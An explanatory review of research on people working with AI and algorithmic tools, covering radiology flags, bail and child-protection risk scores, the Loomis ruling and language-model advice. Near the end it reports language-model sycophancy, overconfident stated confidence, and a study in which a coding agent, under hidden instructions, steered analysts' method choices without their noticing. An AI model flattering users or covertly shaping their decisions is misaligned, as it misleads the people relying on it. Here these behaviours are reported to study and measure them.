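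*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect. But they did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

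The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in almost all the experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a tool.

They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

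| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the mistakes of people and AI had been unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Combining their judgments could have improved accuracy considerably in both tasks, but people achieved most of that gain only with the birds. With the reviews, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI output.

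The average of 0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI improved on people alone. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone. In that comparison, the average was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis, and +0.19 for producing open-ended content such as text, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Many participants were students or people recruited online, so the results are only a rough guide to how doctors would perform.

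AI tools have improved since 2023, so they now outperform the person more often, and combinations did worst in those cases. But a negative score alone isn't enough to decide whether to remove the person. Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who slightly lowers a tool's accuracy but catches its few disastrous errors may be well worth keeping.

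The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback.

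In studies with feedback, people and AI working together had an average score of +0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 in studies without it. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to 0.69. It was larger when the AI also explained its outputs, with scores of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One possible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany correct outputs.

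This evidence is suggestive at best. No study in the set randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, and the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 effect sizes. Feedback is also not enough by itself. The clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues received it after every case and still accepted many wrong recommendations. Berger and colleagues add that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home may never find out whether that was a mistake.

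### Five years of flags for lung clots

Hospital staff can use a tool for years, unlike most participants in experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an American health system that introduced a tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The data cover 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists, from before and after the tool was introduced. The tool moved each scan it flagged to the top of the queue and marked the suspicious area.

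Radiologists' diagnoses matched the tool's output on 96.7% of scans, but about 81% would have matched by chance, because the radiologists and the tool each found a clot in only about one scan in ten. The rate at which radiologists rejected the tool's flags is more informative. It fell from 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second, then levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the tool had not flagged.

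Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. All three would reduce rejections, and the researchers have no independent verdict on each scan to show whether the rejected flags were wrong.

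The same fall in rejections can be very good or very bad, depending on how many flags are false. Suppose that 10 of every 100 flags are false. Radiologists who reject 30 flags, including all the false ones, dismiss 20 real clots. If they later reject 12, again including all the false ones, they dismiss only two. But if 30 of every 100 flags are false and radiologists at first reject exactly those, they make no mistakes. If they later reject only 12 of them, they diagnose 18 people with clots they don't have, and may give them blood thinners they don't need.

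Other figures are inconclusive. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they had the tool and 10.3% afterwards, and patients' death rates hardly changed. This is some evidence that the tool did not do serious harm, but a tool that caused as many errors as it prevented would produce similar figures. The staff and the tool's display also changed over the period.

Second scans provide a little more evidence, which weakly suggests that about two-thirds of the rejections were right. Among patients whose flag a radiologist had rejected and who had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the tool found a clot on the second scan in 31% and no clot in 65%. This evidence is limited because the percentages imply only about 26 such patients, doctors order second scans for people they are still worried about, and clots can form or dissolve in a month. A panel that reread flagged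 scans from each year, without seeing the flags, would give a much better answer.

Radiologists also differed from one another, and even after five years some rejected half of the flags while others rejected almost none. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the tool flagged roughly one in ten, so part of this variation must be chance. Radiologists who inspected the tool's evidence for about a quarter of flags accepted 91% of flags, while those who inspected it least and those who inspected it most both accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists reject flags because they pay them little attention, while others reject them after looking closely. A hospital that counted only rejections could not distinguish these groups.

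### Algorithm aversion and other reasons for under-reliance

In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. This tendency is harmful because anyone who uses a tool for long enough will see it fail. If a doctor who is right in 70 cases out of 100 abandons a tool that is right in 90, the doctor will get 20 more cases wrong in every 100.

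Aversion is probably not the main reason radiologists underused CheXpert. Only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. The lung-clot study also fits poorly with a general aversion, since radiologists must have seen false flags yet rejected fewer over time. The most sceptical radiologists may be an exception. The highest rejection rates fell from about 65% to 30% in two years and then rose to about 50%, though the rise could also reflect better judgment or small numbers.

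People can under-use a tool they don't dislike because they overrate their own evidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that online fact-checkers who saw an AI system's probability that a statement was true treated their own information as much more reliable than it was. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that some of them overrode the system even when it gave a 95% chance that the statement was true. According to Moehring, radiologists weighed their own readings about correctly but gave the tool too little weight.

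The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Evidence of a tool's accuracy might help someone who underrates the tool, while someone who overrates her own judgment needs to see how often she is wrong. Neither kind of evidence would correct double-counting. A radiologist who gave the output more weight without allowing for the overlap could become less accurate when the tool was unsure.

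## Overriding risk scores in courts and child protection

When a judge detains a defendant whom a tool rated safe to release, nobody finds out whether the tool was right, because a person in jail has little chance to commit a new offence or miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which defendants' outcomes they can see.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 who go free, eight are arrested again. If ten of the 20 would also have been arrested if released, the judge identified risky people very well. If none would have been, the judge jailed 20 people unnecessarily. The court's records would be the same in both cases. Child-protection agencies have a similar problem, since they may never hear about abuse in a family they chose not to investigate, and they cannot know how a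 child they removed would have fared at home.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

Many courts assign cases by rota, which offers one way round the problem. The judge a defendant gets then depends on the time of the arrest, so judges who work the same kinds of shift see similar defendants on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this to compare bail judges with an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city.

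Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested. A second judge releases 90% of such defendants, and 14% of those released do. If the trend continues, the rate would be about 16% for a judge who released everyone below the cut-off. Using the algorithm to release everyone below the cut-off would give the same rate, even though that includes people whom real judges detained. The estimate is most trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone, because then the researchers don't have to extend the trend far.

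The researchers then chose a cut-off for each judge at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge did. Without this step, a strict judge would look skilled merely for releasing few people. The effect of a judge's discretion is

misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest, though arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The other 90% did worse, and nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

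The better judges differed from the rest in how they used information the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often, used its inputs in much the same way, and had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. Meehl's worry that people find too many broken legs applies to most, but not all, of these judges.

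A court could not simply let the best tenth of judges override the risk scores and require the others to follow them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably. The judges also usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about judges who question a defendant at length.

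### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates an arrested person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules to turn the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers arranged for court officials to see the PSA in a randomly chosen half of first hearings between 2017 and 2019.

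Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how such a trial gets round selective labels. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended if released without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But it equals the number of people who would not have offended, minus those of them whom the judge released, so

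mistakes = released and offended + all who would not offend − released and did not offend

Random assignment makes the middle term the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance, so the term cancels when researchers subtract one half's mistakes from the other's. Court records contain the remaining terms.

In interim data, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's rate of mistakes. Following the PSA alone would have led to more mistakes than the judge made about who would miss court and who would be arrested for violence, mostly because the PSA recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it.

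This result does not necessarily contradict the bail study, where the algorithm beat most judges, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm and the judges ranked defendants. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%. When most people would not offend, a harsher rule makes more mistakes even if it ranks people just as well. The PSA's threshold may therefore have been the problem, though its ranking was not good either.

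*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Officials who saw the PSA moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among people rated 5 for new offences, 45% were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested again, against 27% in the other group, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without bail but not if given low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions would be of little use to officials making this choice.

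A risk score estimates only what will happen without intervention, so it leaves out how much the intervention would help. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of a new arrest with or without cash bail, and another has a 20% chance without it and 5% with it. The score ranks the first defendant higher, but bail lowers the risk only for the second. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that account for what would happen under each decision and how bad it is to detain someone needlessly. They have worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but have not built such a score for courts to use.

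Their data come from another PSA trial, in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files alone. These judges were much harsher than the tool. When it recommended release without bail, they required cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had. The judges who saw the recommendation and still rejected it were either using other evidence or pursuing another aim, and it is impossible to tell which from the override rate alone.

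### When judges want something else

Judges have legitimate aims at sentencing besides preventing crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that judges received when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed systematically from the recommendations. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the scores less over time.

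Young people reoffend more often, so an accurate score will rate them as risky, but many judges also consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may agree with the score about the risk, so it would be wrong to count that sentence as a prediction error. This is less of a problem for the bail study because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A bail judge who released someone out of mercy would still look bad at predicting risk, but the results were similar across defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, which makes it less likely that motives such as mercy explain them.

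Some judges may follow a tool to protect themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended it. Judges' behavior around elections is consistent with this explanation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and then returned to their earlier behavior, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

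The effect of a score may also depend on the defendant's gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects overall on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

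### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection workers have a better record of overriding a tool. Allegheny County's tool uses county records to estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home. Soon after its launch in August 2016, a software fault made some inputs appear as zero, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have given.

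Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, staff sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the rest. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had picked out families in real need. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly showed its default instruction to investigate, they still sent investigators to 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families for whom the instruction appeared.

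These figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault, because workers who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would have produced the same pattern. But the workers had not ignored the tool in general. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the families who triggered the default, up from 58% of those who would have triggered it before. They seem to have given the score some weight while still judging each family for themselves.

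De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had learned the job without a score and could still open the original records, which showed the missing history. Newer staff in Allegheny, who have always had the tool, may be worse at reading the records unaided. Most of the errors were also small.

Workers do not always notice when a tool changes. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes an American immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. After that, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers who chose release.

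### Racial gaps and injured children

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in such gaps by the end of 2017. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes an evaluation that also found no "large or consistent" racial differences in outcomes, and little gain in accuracy.

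Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used data up to 2019 in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* and found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by about 3 points and the gap in removals from home by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change was among cases with the highest scores, which are investigated unless a supervisor decides otherwise. The researchers checked the result on removals against reports that the county had to investigate by law, which the tool could not have affected. Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so replication by others would be valuable. The study judged mistakes by later removals, so it missed any harm the county never learned of.

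Hospital records give a better measure because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their families. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used these records in a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some families but not for others, and they were free to ignore it. Children in families whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

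The teams achieved this without investigating more families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score meant they did not have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed, such as a new person in the home. They may also have considered which children an investigation would help, rather than which were at greatest risk. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate families with high scores would have produced worse results. This estimate relies on statistical modelling because the law did not allow a trial in which the tool decided alone.

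The workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they had details of a fresh allegation that the tool did not use, and they discussed each case with colleagues. A judge reads a report that the score already largely summarises, so the workers' evidence overlapped less with their score than a judge's does.

### State v. Loomis

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* set limits on how judges in the state may use COMPAS. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. He scored high risk on all three COMPAS scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime.

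Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret, and that a sentence based on group data was not an individual one. An expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community.

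The court also required a written warning with every COMPAS report given to a sentencing judge. The warning must say that the formula is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. It must also say that some studies had questioned whether the tool rates too many minority defendants as high risk, and that such tools need to be rechecked regularly as populations change.

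The court's distinction is hard to apply. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, in which case the score had no effect. If a score does change a sentence, it is decisive, however many other factors the judge lists. The rule would be workable if judges asked whether the other evidence could justify the sentence on its own, much as the Kentucky judge in the Osorio case asked whether police had anything besides a face-recognition match.

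### Do the warnings change decisions?

The best available test suggests that the Wisconsin warnings about risk scores don't change bail decisions. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports an experiment in which 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar experience judged 50 real past defendants with the help of a machine's prediction. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending, and their confidence, but did not make them better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend. Using plainer wording or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were made no real difference.

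These were laypeople deciding on bail, and trained judges passing sentence might respond differently. But there is good reason to expect little from the warnings. A judge cannot learn from "not validated in Wisconsin" whether a score is too high or too low, or by how much. The warning also applies equally to every defendant, so a judge cannot use it to decide which scores to doubt. The Harvard Law Review (2017) made a related criticism, that the warning mentions objections to the tools but not their strength. A judge could do more with a local figure, such as the share of Wisconsin defendants rated 8 who were arrested again within two years.

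### How much discretion to allow

The bail study is the strongest evidence for limiting overrides. If nine judges in ten make worse predictions than the algorithm, requiring them to follow it would prevent misconduct without jailing more people. Discretion can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that the racial gap in detention in Kentucky grew after the state introduced a risk score, partly because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

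Other evidence supports allowing overrides. Dane County's judge made better decisions than the PSA would have made alone, and Allegheny's workers limited the harm from a fault that full automation would have passed on to families. Whether overrides help in a given place depends on the tool, what information the staff have that it lacks, and how much time they have. Most of these studies cover a single jurisdiction, so a court that copies another's policy has little basis for expecting the same results.

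Allegheny's default is a sensible compromise because it makes overrides harder without forbidding them. It works best if the supervisor has information besides the score. A supervisor who sees only the score will tend to enforce it, as the immigration supervisors did.

Some objections to risk scores would remain even if the predictions improved. Due process requires that people can see and contest the evidence against them, and a secret formula can prevent this however accurate it is. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) objects that some of the Allegheny tool's inputs "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators". A parent can't undo an old record, even if it helps predict harm. Contesting the evidence can also make a score more accurate, since a defendant may be the only person who knows that an entry in the file is wrong.

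Mercy is hard to evaluate because a judge can claim it for any lenient decision, including one based on a bad guess about risk. Courts could ask judges to record whether they are overriding a score because they disagree with its estimate of risk or because something else matters more. Researchers could then check the first kind of override against outcomes, using the methods above. The second kind calls for checking whether the law permits the reason and whether the judge applies it equally to similar defendants. The law should not protect leniency as mercy if a judge grants it to young white defendants because of their age but not to young Black defendants.

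## Written answers and advice from language models

Written advice from a language model is harder to check than a risk score. A court can compare a defendant's score with what happened to earlier defendants who had the same score. Suppose a doctor describes a 68-year-old woman with fever and confusion to a language model, which returns a paragraph with a likely diagnosis, some reasons and a suggested next step. The hospital can't check this advice in the same way, because it doesn't have records of many earlier patients for whom the model wrote the same paragraph.

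### What the user types and what comes back

Developers test language models on exam questions and written cases, but users can ask about anything. A model that answers 90% of licensing exam questions correctly may do much better or worse on questions about drug doses for patients with failing kidneys. Companies also replace the model behind a product while keeping the product's name, so a test from last year may have been run on a different model.

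A chatbot has only the information its user types, whereas Epic's sepsis model uses the same fields for every patient. This can help, because a doctor can include a remark from a patient's daughter that her mother has not been herself since morning. But if the doctor forgets to mention a new drug, the answer will not take it into account.

The doctor may also include her own opinion in her question. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes as tailoring answers to what the user seems to want to hear. In its subtler form, the model adopts the user's interpretation and plays down evidence against it. If the doctor writes "I think this is a urinary infection, do you agree?", a yes partly reflects her own opinion, much as a sepsis flag triggered by an antibiotic order partly reflects the judgment of whoever placed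 the order.

Suppose a model agrees with 90% of a doctor's correct diagnoses and 60% of her wrong ones. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so if she was 70% sure of a diagnosis, she should now be 78% sure. Disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and should lower her confidence to 37%. She would learn more from the model's agreement if she had asked an open question without stating her own view.

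Rewording a prompt does not always change the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test of two coding agents, which are programs that write and run their own analysis code. The agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view before analysing data, but their estimates barely moved, whereas human researchers' estimates had shifted towards their own attitudes. The agents changed some of their methods, but not in the way that researchers with anti-immigration views did. If rephrasing a question changes the answer, at least one of the answers is unreliable, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong, because the same model produced it both times from the same training.

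Unlike most scores, written advice comes with reasons. These are useful when a reader can check them, for example by looking up a dose. But they are not a record of how the model reached its answer. The model generates them as text, just as it generates the answer, and it can write a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one.

### Confidence in words and numbers

When a model writes "likely", one doctor may read it as 60% and another as 90%. Asking the model for a number removes that ambiguity and lets users check the model's calibration. But the number is also generated text, and it may not be calibrated.

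Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested AI agents' stated confidence in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence score. The team then gave a final answer. When the people and the AI disagreed, using the confidence scores to pick the right answer was hardly better than chance. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent gave carbon with 93% confidence and the other gave nitrogen, the correct answer, with 87%. In another round, an agent was 90% confident that a question described Willy Wonka, when the correct answer was Christ.

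A person most needs a confidence score when the AI's answer conflicts with her own opinion. Scores may look better across all questions because the easy ones, on which everyone agrees, raise both confidence and accuracy. The tournament's question writers also tried to write questions that were hard for both people and AI, and the agents used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a user can't tell from the score itself.

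A short record of past answers can reveal severe overconfidence. If a model's 90% confidence is accurate, only about 1% of sets of 20 such answers will contain six or more errors. A doctor who counts six errors in 20 answers has good reason to distrust the model's 90% confidence on similar questions. But 20 answers are too few to tell whether its accuracy is 90% or 85%.

The players handled the agents fairly well despite the poor scores. Teams missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong AI answer in 1.7%. Their errors fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. They did worst when one of the two agents repeated their initial mistake, evidently because the agreement reassured them too much. In those cases, they missed the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

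Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, even though coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. The explanation for carbon used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, so a player who checked only the method would have accepted it.

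### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

Doctors trained to use language models can still make mistakes by following their advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

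Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

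These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those three fell by about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. The trial cannot rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Their objection is supported by the experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. So the trial cannot establish the "automation bias" in its title. The result still matters to hospitals about to give their doctors a chatbot, because the chatbot will sometimes be wrong and a 20-hour course did not prevent the damage.

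The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether physicians who received three sound recommendations and three flawed ones did better or worse than they would have alone. A study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute included an unaided group. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports that 416 people judged AI answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, some of them with an AI assistant. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, people gave the right verdict 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with help. Gains in the other cases hid this loss, which matters more than the average if the purpose of the check is to catch rare, dangerous errors.

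### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A doctor who admits she doesn't know what is wrong with a patient can order another test or call a specialist. AI advice may make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

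The researchers chose these questions so that the AI would be wrong. Small visual details rarely appear in the text that language models learn from, and the model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost never answered the questions correctly. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask the AI for advice. In a repeat of the experiment with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

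Later experiments added payments for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, in which these participants were reminded of the payments before every question.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
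| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With payments, the average participant lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. Among people with AI, payments led them to ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically in the last experiment, people without payments declined to answer only 1% of the time.

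A person who has no idea of the answer, and then gets one from a usually reliable source, has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants could not have known that beforehand. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and many people have found chatbots right more often than that. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest questions.

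When people used AI, the share of right answers fell from 28% to 11%, so some people must have dropped answers they would have got right alone. They also became far too confident. In the third experiment, people without AI or payments rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% right. With AI, average confidence was 76 and only 10% of answers were right.

The experiments don't show how often this happens with ordinary questions, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. They may well do so, and would then usually be better off. The danger is in questions like those about the film details, where the model has little relevant information but writes an answer anyway. A doctor can sometimes recognise such questions, for example when she asks about a local hospital's procedures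 or a drug approved last month and the model has no access to current documents.

### When both options are defensible

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, but much professional advice concerns choices that don't have one. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial of such choices by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand or end an advice service for farmers.

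Each analyst faced four choices about method, such as whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. Both options were always defensible, but the choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was a gain of only 3% to 4%. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

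The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean that it had no influence. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, the option it favoured determined about 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have picked the same option either way. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side than if it favoured theirs.

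A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding or ending the service. This had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent influenced the conclusion mainly through choices that looked technical, so an analyst who scrutinised only its final recommendation would have missed most of its influence.

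When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because a person asked why she chose yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for using it, wherever she first heard that reason, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. People also fail to acknowledge influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it.

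It is hard to say whether the analysts relied on the agent too much, because both options were acceptable. If an analyst has no preference between two equally good methods, taking the agent's suggestion saves time without making the analysis worse. It can also be reasonable for an analyst to switch methods after hearing a good argument.

The analysts heard a good argument for only one side. The agent would have made an equally honest case for the other option if the coin had landed differently, so the quality of its case was little evidence that its option was better. Its reasons could all be true without explaining why it recommended that option. An analyst could have learned this by asking for the best case against the agent's suggestion.

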